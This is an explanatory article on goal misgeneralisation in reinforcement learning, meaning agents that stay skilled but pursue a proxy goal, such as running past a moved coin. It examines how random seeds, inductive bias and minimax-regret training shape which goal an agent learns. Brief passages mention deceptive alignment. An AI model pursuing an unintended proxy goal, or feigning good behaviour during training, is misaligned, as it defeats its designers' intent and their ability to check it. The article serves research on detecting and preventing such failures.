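# Differences between random seeds in goal misgeneralisation

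## What goal misgeneralisation is and what a random seed changes

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system acts competently in a new kind of situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. In the best-known case, a video-game agent reliably collected a coin during training, then ran past the coin once researchers moved it. Much of the research uses small agents in simple games because researchers can repeat the whole training process and control what differs between runs. Training involves chance events that depend on a single number, the random seed. Two agents that differ only in their seed can do equally well on everything that resembles their training and still head for different objects elsewhere. How often this happens matters to anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about a training method from testing one agent.

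### Reward, policy and two kinds of test

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each available action. In the game experiments below, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does for every possible screen image, including images unlike any in training.

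The designer writes the reward function, which might give ten points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. This function shapes the agent's weights only during training. The trained agent acts on what is on the screen, whether or not any reward follows. It can therefore pursue a goal that differs from the one the reward function specified, even when the designer made no mistake in writing that function.

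An in-distribution test uses situations of the same kind as the training data, such as new levels from the same level generator. An agent that passes has learned more than a list of memorised moves. An out-of-distribution test uses situations of a different kind, such as levels with the coin in an unusual place. Suppose the intended goal is to reach the coin, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level in training. Then "go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, because the two goals call for different actions there. A test without distinguishing situations cannot show which of the two goals an agent has learned, even if the agent scores highly.

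### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks are small and their experiments are now dated, but later work still uses their definitions and test cases.

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, 10, for reaching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

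An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects does not by itself show what it was heading for. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often an agent would touch an *invisible* coin, which is the rate to expect if the agent is completely indifferent to coins. Even agents that had never met a moved coin in training missed it less often than this baseline predicts. They may therefore be weakly drawn to the coin, which makes the result slightly less clean than the usual account of CoinRun.

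Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the experiment with a different algorithm and found that CoinRun agents earned nearly identical rewards whether the moved coin was visible or not, which is closer to pure indifference to the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, instead compared a trained agent with a crude policy that only ever moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the crude policy in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute the small gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. That difference in skill makes the invisible coin a better comparison, because making the coin invisible changes what the agent can see but not its skill.

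Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved goal generalisation, and more randomisation helped further. On those levels, an agent that runs past the coin loses reward, so training can separate the two goals. Shah and colleagues got a similar effect with a milder change. Agents trained only with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

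The 2% threshold does not hold in every environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid maze where the cheese was usually in one corner. Ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

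An agent can fail in a new situation in two ways. In a capability failure, it no longer does anything effective. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this in slides for their conference talk by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's screen image. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a scripted expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. A capable agent with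 the wrong goal can therefore do worse than an incapable one, which is the main reason safety researchers treat the two failures separately.

The distinction also affects measurement, because a single success rate would mix capability failures with goal failures. In the experiment with randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues counted the two separately. A capability failure was an agent dying or getting stuck on an ordinary level, and a goal failure was an agent missing the coin and reaching the end of a level where the coin had been moved.

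They also expressed the distinction mathematically. A path τ is the record of where an agent went in one episode. Its probability averaged over many policies that each pursue some goal is p_agt(τ), and its probability averaged over arbitrary rules that map observations to actions without pursuing a goal is p_dev(τ). A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In other words, its paths look more like the pursuit of a goal than the output of an arbitrary rule, but the goal is not the one the designer rewards.

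They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. A path that led efficiently to the *old* location of the goal was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as a path to the correct location. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that nobody can run this calculation for a large environment. It also needs a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each. In practice, researchers propose a goal, build a situation that would reveal it, and observe how the agent behaves.

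"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require a system to represent a goal internally or want to reach it. They also point out that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting, so that behaviour may not be enough to identify a single goal.

### Corners, colours and keys

The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues varied what the agent could mistake for its goal. In the first maze task, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese is somewhere else, the trained agent still goes to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and made the region larger from one set of training runs to the next. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew,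 but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So an agent can keep using a proxy even when the training data count somewhat against it.

In the second maze task, the reward in training comes from a yellow diagonal line placed at random, which removes position as a cue. The test maze holds a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each of which shares one feature with the training object. Excluding mazes in which the only way to the gem led through the line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This percentage measures goal preference, which is how often an agent reaches one object before another when a test offers both. The paper describes one agent making all 102 choices, so they estimate that agent's preference to within about six percentage points either way but don't show how a second agent would choose.

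It is also not obvious that anything went wrong in this case. Colour and shape predicted reward equally well in training, and the reward function never ranked a red line against a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The test where the cheese moves doesn't depend on the designer's intention in this way, because the reward function already favours one behaviour.

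In the remaining game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

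The result most relevant to seeds came from a closer look at CoinRun. The training method uses an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and so helps to train the actor. The two share most of one network. The critic's estimates rose sharply at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The proxy could therefore have been "move right" or "move to the wall". To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall and onwards in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same training data and reward, and testing on ordinary levels or levels with a moved coin would not have revealed the difference.

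### What the seed fixes

A computer generates its "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from the random seed, so the same seed yields the same sequence. In the training of a game agent, these numbers typically set the network's starting weights, select the levels, and decide which actions the agent tries. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes maze agents that were retrained many times, with the seed determining the starting weights and the training levels. The training recipe is everything that stays the same when only the seed changes: the source of the data, the architecture, the algorithm and its settings. A training run is one complete execution of the recipe.

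A single run also produces many agents, because the weights change with every update. Researchers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, each of which is a complete agent. They then choose which checkpoint to test, usually based on reward. For their CoinRun replication, Shah and colleagues trained with ten seeds, took the checkpoint with the best mean reward from each run, tested it on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over the seeds.

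Averaging across seeds is a sensible way to measure a recipe's overall behaviour, but it hides seed variation, the spread in behaviour among models that share a recipe and differ in seed. An average reward of 5 out of 10 could come from ten agents that each get the coin half the time, or from five that always get it and five that never do. For one of their other games, Shah and colleagues dropped the best and worst of the ten seeds before averaging. This makes the estimate of a typical agent more stable, but it removes the agents most relevant to studying the spread.

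Two CoinRun agents trained with the same recipe but different seeds have equal in-distribution skill if they earn the same average reward, up to sampling error, on fresh levels with the coin in its usual place. Their weights will differ, and they may jump at different moments. Equal reward doesn't show whether either agent is heading for the coin. One could be seeking the coin and the other just running right, and both would earn full reward on these levels. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would therefore not tell them apart.

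Goal misgeneralisation is a case of underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training task equally well. Shah and colleagues say that which of them training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some of these solutions rather than others, and on random effects such as the starting weights. The inductive biases come from the training recipe, and the random effects come from the seed.

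How much inductive bias and the seed each contribute is an empirical question that matters for predicting what an agent will do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the general problem as predicting an agent's behaviour in unseen environments from its training pipeline, and compares over 100 pipelines to do this. Such predictions can hold for each agent a pipeline produces if inductive bias almost entirely determines the goal learned, but they can at best give probabilities if the goal often depends on the seed.

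Langosco and colleagues report in a single sentence that the behaviour in each experiment was "consistent across multiple random seeds for training", and the conference version of the paper gives the number of seeds as ten. This is evidence for inductive bias, because if each run were equally likely to pursue the coin or the right-hand wall, ten runs would hardly ever agree. Ten runs can easily miss a rare exception, though, and the agreement holds only for the tests that the researchers happened to run. On levels with a moved coin, a group of agents that all "move right" looks exactly like a mixed group in which some "move to the wall", and the researchers needed a stranger level with a permeable wall to tell these goals apart. Similarly, the maze agents faced a yellow gem and a red line, and they might not have agreed if the test had offered a different pair of objects.

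## Why training can leave the choice of goal open

When several policies score equally well in training, something other than the score must determine which one a run learns. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive biases and random effects.

Shah and colleagues count a failure to generalise as goal misgeneralisation only if the model has the capabilities the intended goal calls for in the test setting, and its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. Their provisional definition counts a model as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further tuning compared with learning from scratch. The capability requirement makes their account stricter than that of Langosco and colleagues, who require only goal-directed behaviour and low reward. If an agent ran competently to the wall but would have to learn almost from scratch to stop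 for a coin on the way, Langosco and colleagues would count that as goal misgeneralisation, while Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure.

The candidate goals can also form a range. In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth having. In 200-step test episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

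The short episodes did contain enough information to distinguish these goals, since the agent sometimes got a reward for eating an apple and never got one for a shield. But an agent that always prefers shields still does well in 25 steps, and Shah and colleagues think this is enough to make goal misgeneralisation possible. If so, different seeds could also produce agents at different points along the range.

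The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples, each evaluating an expression with exactly two unknowns. The intended rule was to ask for the unknown values and then answer. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" The rule "ask at least one question first" fits all ten examples as well as the intended rule does.

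### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about how rare the situations that distinguish a true goal from a proxy goal must be before training can miss the difference. The theorem concerns an environment with many levels. A policy's return in a level is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

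They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level cannot penalise a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. In their version of the cheese maze, the proxy is to reach the top left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there until time runs out and earn nothing under the true goal. Another mouse might cross the cheese on its way to the corner, so the definition requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy does badly.

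A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1. Since real training never finds the exact optimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average training return is within some small amount ε of the best possible. They prove in Theorem 1 that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls more than β × C short of the best true return there.

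With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the proof builds a policy that pursues the proxy on every level and, on each distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than 0.5. The policy loses nothing on 99% of training levels. On the other 1% it loses more than 0.5 and at most 1, so its average training return is between 0.005 and 0.01 below the best, well within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment, it loses more than 0.5 on 90% of levels, so its average return is more than 0.45 below the best.

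A policy with the right goal could easily earn less reward in training than one that pursues the proxy. If it loses 0.015 on every level through small detours, its training return is below that of the proxy-pursuing policy, although in deployment it still loses only 0.015 per level. A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the highest training reward would then keep the proxy-pursuing policy.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient for the problem but not necessary. If pursuing the proxy loses just over 0.5 on each distinguishing level, a policy that does so stays within 0.02 of the best return until α is nearly 0.04. More distinguishing levels do eventually help, because a policy within ε of the best training return can lose at most ε/α on average across the distinguishing training levels. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.1, that limit is 0.2. With α = 0.01 it is 2, which is uninformative because the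 loss cannot exceed 1. These limits carry over to deployment only if the distinguishing levels there resemble those in training.

The theorem does not give the probability that a run ends with such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write, "rather than modeling inductive bias, we characterize the *possibility* of goal misgeneralization". The set of near-optimal policies includes rules for acting that no network would plausibly learn. The theorem is therefore compatible with a training recipe that produces the intended goal on every seed, the proxy on every seed, or each on half of the seeds. Distinguishing these cases requires an account of how a run arrives at one policy from the set.

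### Do simpler solutions win?

One account is that networks strongly favour simple functions, where a function is the rule from inputs to outputs that a network's weights implement. The best evidence for this comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on a few training examples. Mingard and colleagues investigated whether the preference for simple functions comes from SGD or from the networks themselves.

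"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S perfectly. The first, P_SGD(f | S), is the probability that a training run from random starting weights ends at f. To estimate it, a typical experiment trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks, stopped each one at its first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. The second, P_B(f | S), involves no training. It is the probability that randomly drawn weights implement f, given that they fit S. Collecting enough random draws that fit S is impractical, so the paper approximates P_B with Gaussian processes, which describe the behaviour of very wide random networks.

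The two probabilities correlated closely across several architectures and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions that all fit the training data, and the high-probability functions were simple and made few errors on test data. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simple functions comes mainly from how weights map to functions. Most random settings of the weights that fit the data implement a simple function, and training mostly finds such functions too. The optimiser and settings such as batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

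Even a strong preference for simplicity should make seeds agree only if one goal is much simpler than its rivals. For two functions that both fit the training data, the ratio of their P_B values equals the ratio of the probabilities that an untrained random network implements them. If "go right" is 999 times as probable as "go to the coin", and no other function fits the data, about one seed in a thousand will produce an agent that seeks the coin. If the two are equally probable, about half the seeds will.

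There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this to game agents. Mingard and colleagues studied only two-class classification with a fixed training set, whereas a game agent's actions determine what data it sees. They also treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a chosen set of test inputs. Such networks could still disagree on other inputs, which is where goal misgeneralisation occurs.

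Training may favour a simpler goal even if it earns somewhat less reward. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shape AI systems, reviews a theory predicting that Bayesian learning can sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex, accurate one. The paper warns that because human values are complex, many sets of training data may lead models to learn a simplistic and dangerous substitute. The theory could also help explain why Langosco and colleagues' mice kept relying on location after the cheese had begun to move around within the corner region.

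An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrates the difference between inductive bias and the seed. In their game Cheese on a Dish, the mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The network's input is a stack of grids marking the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. In the main experiments, the dish had six identical grids and the cheese had one. The five extra copies add no information but make a policy based on the dish easier to learn. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was somewhat robust even when very few levels separated the cheese from the dish. With more copies, training was much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

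Now suppose there is one dish grid and the dish never leaves the cheese in training. The two grids are identical at every moment, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount. Any difference between those weights at the end was already there at the start. A consistent preference for the cheese or the dish can therefore come only from the random starting weights, and so from the seed. An agent with no preference would reach whichever object was more convenient, which may be part of why the agents in this condition looked fairly robust. With six dish grids, the changes to all six sets of weights add up, so training pushes every seed towards the dish.

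### Does the route matter?

The other account is path dependence, in which early or accidental events in training shape the final model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), describes how a feature that the network learns early can "screen off" the need for another feature that would do a similar job. A mouse that first learns to go to the corner already gets nearly all the available reward, so it gains little by learning to recognise cheese. If it had learned to recognise cheese first, the corner would have been the redundant feature.

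Hebbar and Hubinger argue that if path dependence is high, small interventions early in training can have large effects, and a theory of inductive bias has to consider the order in which a network learns things. If it is low, the final result is overdetermined and one can ignore the details of training, much as Mingard and colleagues do when they predict the outcome from random draws of the weights. Low path dependence would therefore, they argue, give less reason to worry that different laboratories using similar training procedures will produce differently aligned systems. *How likely is deception alignment in practice?* (2023), a set of informal notes on a talk, states that different training runs can converge to very different models when path dependence is high, while similar runs reach essentially the same simple model when it is low.

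However, high path dependence does not always make seeds disagree. If the corner is always easier to learn than the cheese, every run will learn it first and end up with the same goal. Seeds diverge if chance affects which goal a run learns first. They can also diverge without any path dependence if two goals are about equally simple, as the odds calculation above shows.

| | Seeds agree | Seeds disagree |
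|---|---|---|
| **Low path dependence** | One goal is much simpler than the others | Two or more goals are about equally simple |
| **High path dependence** | Every run learns the same feature first | Chance decides which feature comes first |

Counting how many seeds pursue each goal is therefore a poor way to choose between the accounts, although those counts are what someone needs to predict the next run. A better test is to change only the early part of training and then continue with identical data. If the change persists in the final agent, the path of training affected the result. Whether goals persist from one stage of training to the next is a separate question for experiments.

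Mingard and colleagues' results favour low path dependence to a first approximation, at least for small classifiers, but they are too limited to extend safely to all networks. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training, Hubinger analyses high and low path dependence separately because he finds both plausible on the evidence. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) still describes the inductive biases of neural networks as "poorly understood". It defines inductive bias as every factor other than the data that influences what a network learns, including the starting weights. By that definition, changing the seed changes part of the inductive bias, because it changes the starting weights.

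### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Another approach is to remove the bad policies from the near-optimal set, so that it matters less which policy a run produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose doing this with minimax expected regret. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Under minimax expected regret, an adversary, in practice a second program, picks the mix on which the current agent has the highest regret, and training aims to make that regret small. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels.

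Theorem 2 guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment. A policy that plays every level optimally has zero regret against any adversary, so the minimax optimum is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on the worst possible mix of levels, and so at most ε on the deployment mix. With ε = 0.02, such a policy loses at most 0.02, whereas under Theorem 1 a policy could lose more than 0.45.

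The guarantee also means that if two seeds both reach this set, their average returns differ by at most ε on any mix of the available levels. The seeds can still differ in how they choose between options that the reward function does not rank, such as a yellow gem and a red line.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The adversary must have access to distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct on them. The adversary's mistakes weaken the bound in proportion to their size. The policy must also be able to see everything that matters about the level. Otherwise, there may be no policy that does well on all levels at once, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) identifies a related problem. Once the agent reaches the regret bound on all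 levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall any further, and learning can stagnate.

An adversary that looks for levels with a low *return* can end up choosing mostly unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in typically around 80% of the levels the adversary stored. Agents trained this way performed poorly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero on a level that no agent can solve.

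### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the approaches in three games on a 13-by-13 grid: Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. In their version of Keys and Chests, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are roughly non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

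The ordinary method, domain randomisation, draws fresh levels from the fixed training mix. The regret-based methods train on a store of 4,096 levels where the agent's regret seems highest. One of them, prioritised level replay, can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. In the main experiments these edits could move walls or the mouse but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only from existing ones. Each regret-based method had two variants. One estimated the best possible return from the highest return so far on that level, and the other computed it exactly with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in few real tasks.

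| Game | Seeds | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | about 10% | All four variants robust at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | about 1% | Robust at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret robust; ACCEL with estimated regret worse than ordinary training |

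ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive α tested. Prioritised level replay with estimated regret was the least robust regret-based method overall. ACCEL did poorly in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret, because the estimate relies on the highest return so far. With only three chests in the maze, an agent rarely achieves a high return by luck, so the estimate understates what is possible and the adversary misses the levels that matter.

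At α = 0, there were no distinguishing levels for the main methods to find. ACCEL still prevented goal misgeneralisation in this case when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese freely. They also checked that agents failed because they were pursuing the wrong goal rather than because they lacked skill. The agents did well on non-distinguishing levels, except for Keys and Chests agents that had never trained on such levels, and when their true return on distinguishing levels was low, their return under the proxy goal was high.

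Longer training also helped a little, as expected if it reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, when ordinary training continued past the usual 200 million steps, it gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. At lower values of α, ordinary training still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

All the main results are averages over seeds, with a band of one standard error on either side. The standard error is the standard deviation between seeds divided by the square root of the number of seeds, so with eight seeds the standard deviation is about 2.8 times the standard error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not say whether regret-based training narrows this spread. It must narrow it where the average is close to the highest achievable return, because one agent in eight that never reached the cheese would lower the average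 by an eighth. An intermediate average could mean either that some seeds reach the cheese and others don't, or that every seed reaches it some of the time.

Mixtures do occur in Cheese in the Corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the first of the eight agents from each condition and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents reliably reached the cheese in most positions but missed it in others. Because only one agent per condition was tested, it is unclear whether another seed would have the same blind spots. Testing more seeds would have been feasible, at least for ordinary training. A run in this game took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so a hundred seeds at a single value of α near the threshold would take about 67 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for the main experiments.

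## A thousand maze agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to reproduce the yellow-line experiment, in which an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Their study is still the most direct test of whether a new seed alone can give an agent a different goal.

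They began with the original code and settings, and noticed that shrinking the images sometimes erased the objects. The program draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. The largest mazes have 25 squares on each side, so each square ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When Langosco and colleagues found that their agent took the gem 89% of the time, the red line was therefore often missing from its input. If the two objects disappear independently, an agent with no preference that heads for whatever it can detect would take the gem about 65% of the time. The flaw weakens the original result but probably doesn't account for all of it.

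Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version. Every maze is 5 by 5 squares, which leaves enough pixels for the objects' shapes to show in the agent's input. The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent never has to step over one object to reach the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original gem and line were slightly different shades of yellow. A training run in this version takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original.

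In the main experiment, 100 agents were each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line, with only the seed differing between runs. All 100 were then tested on the same 1,000 new levels, so differences in their results could not come from being tested on different mazes.

### Scoring skill and preference separately

The measure of capability is the mean number of steps an agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 and an agent that moves at random takes about 96. The mean can be the same for an agent that sometimes gets stuck and one that wanders moderately on every level. A stuck agent stays in the maze until the episode times out at 500 steps, so an agent that takes 4 steps on 90% of levels and gets stuck on the other 10% has a mean of about 54. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say an agent could have a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200, but that this rarely happens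 in practice.

Preference is the share of levels in which the agent reaches a given object first. To estimate how often this happens by accident, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, much as Langosco and colleagues had done with an invisible coin. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time, so they count 80% as a full preference. An agent that aims for the gem in a fraction q of levels should have a gem preference of about 0.2 + 0.6q, or 80% if it always aims for the gem, 50% if it does so half the time and 20% if it never does. A preference well above 80% suggests that the agent steers around the other object.

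The 20% figure comes from one agent, so the scale is approximate. Sampling error is small because each preference is measured over 1,000 levels, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, while opposite full preferences are 60 points apart.

A score of 50% is harder to interpret. The agent might go to whichever object is closer, or it might go for the gem in some kinds of maze and the line in others. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice was "often inexplicable". They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. If something similar happens in the mazes, two agents that both score 50% could behave differently on most levels.

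### The same agents agree on red and split on green

The first agent reproduced the original result, reaching the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of levels and taking 4 steps on average. Most of the 100 agents behaved similarly, although several were just as skilful but had no preference for either object. A researcher who had trained only ten of them might well have reported that different seeds produce similar behaviour.

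Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same 100 agents. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most kept their skills. In a post about the paper, they describe two fully capable agents, named after their seeds. Agent-3016 prefers the green line, and Agent-3472 prefers the yellow gem. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem again, and some lost part of their capability.

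Each agent had the same weights in all three tests, so the differences between agents were already present in the test with the red line, where most of them behaved alike. Agreement between seeds on one pair of objects is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on another pair, even if the two pairs differ only in the colour of one object.

### Yellow is red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the split by the way a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. On a black background, the objects have these values:

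| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| White line or gem | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The yellow line appears in the red and green channels at once, so an agent can learn to find it through either. Nothing in training favours one channel over the other, apart from whatever else in the maze happens to be red or green. An agent that relies only on the green channel has no way to detect a red line. If each agent simply goes to whatever it can detect, the two kinds of agent should behave as follows:

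| Test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | No preference (50%) | Gem (80%) |
| Yellow gem or green line | Gem (80%) | No preference (50%) |
| Yellow gem or blue line | Gem (80%) | Gem (80%) |
| Green line or red line | Red line (80%) | Green line (80%) |

The red and green tests came out very differently even though yellow contains equal amounts of both colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds were the cause. The game uses nine background textures whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels, which can make an object easier to detect in one channel than in another. When they trained and tested 100 new agents on a black background, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. A grey background also removed the asymmetry, although the agents lost much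 more capability. The backgrounds are part of the training recipe, so here the recipe affects how common each preference is among the agents, and the seed determines which preference a particular agent gets.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested the black-background agents on a green line against a red line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which would make sense if they used both channels. The agents that preferred the red line lost some capability, but those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse might explain this.

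If the channel explanation is right, the agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also be the ones that prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second. The relationship is clear but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. With 1,000 levels per agent, sampling noise is too small to explain much of the remaining variance.

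The regression also doesn't isolate the effect of relying on the green channel, because both preferences involve the red line. Anything that makes an agent avoid or overlook that line will raise both scores. A more direct test would set one channel to zero in an ordinary training maze and check whether the agent still finds the yellow line.

### Why some agents prefer the line

Many of the first 100 agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, which the channel explanation does not account for. The line and the gem both have a value of 255 in the green channel, so an agent that uses that channel should have no preference between them. An agent that uses the red channel should prefer the gem.

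Something besides visibility must favour the line, and the obvious candidate is its shape. Suppose an agent gives each object a score by adding r if the object appears in the red channel, g if it appears in the green channel and s if it is a line, and then goes for the object with the higher score. The scores are:

- yellow gem: r + g
- red line: r + s
- green line: g + s

The gem beats the red line if g is greater than s, and loses to the green line if s is greater than r. With r = 1, s = 2 and g = 3, the gem beats the red line by 4 to 3 and loses to the green line by 5 to 4. Such an agent relies mainly on the green channel but also responds to shape, so it would look like a colour-seeker in the first test and a shape-seeker in the second. For Agent-3472, which prefers the gem to the green line, r would have to be greater than s.

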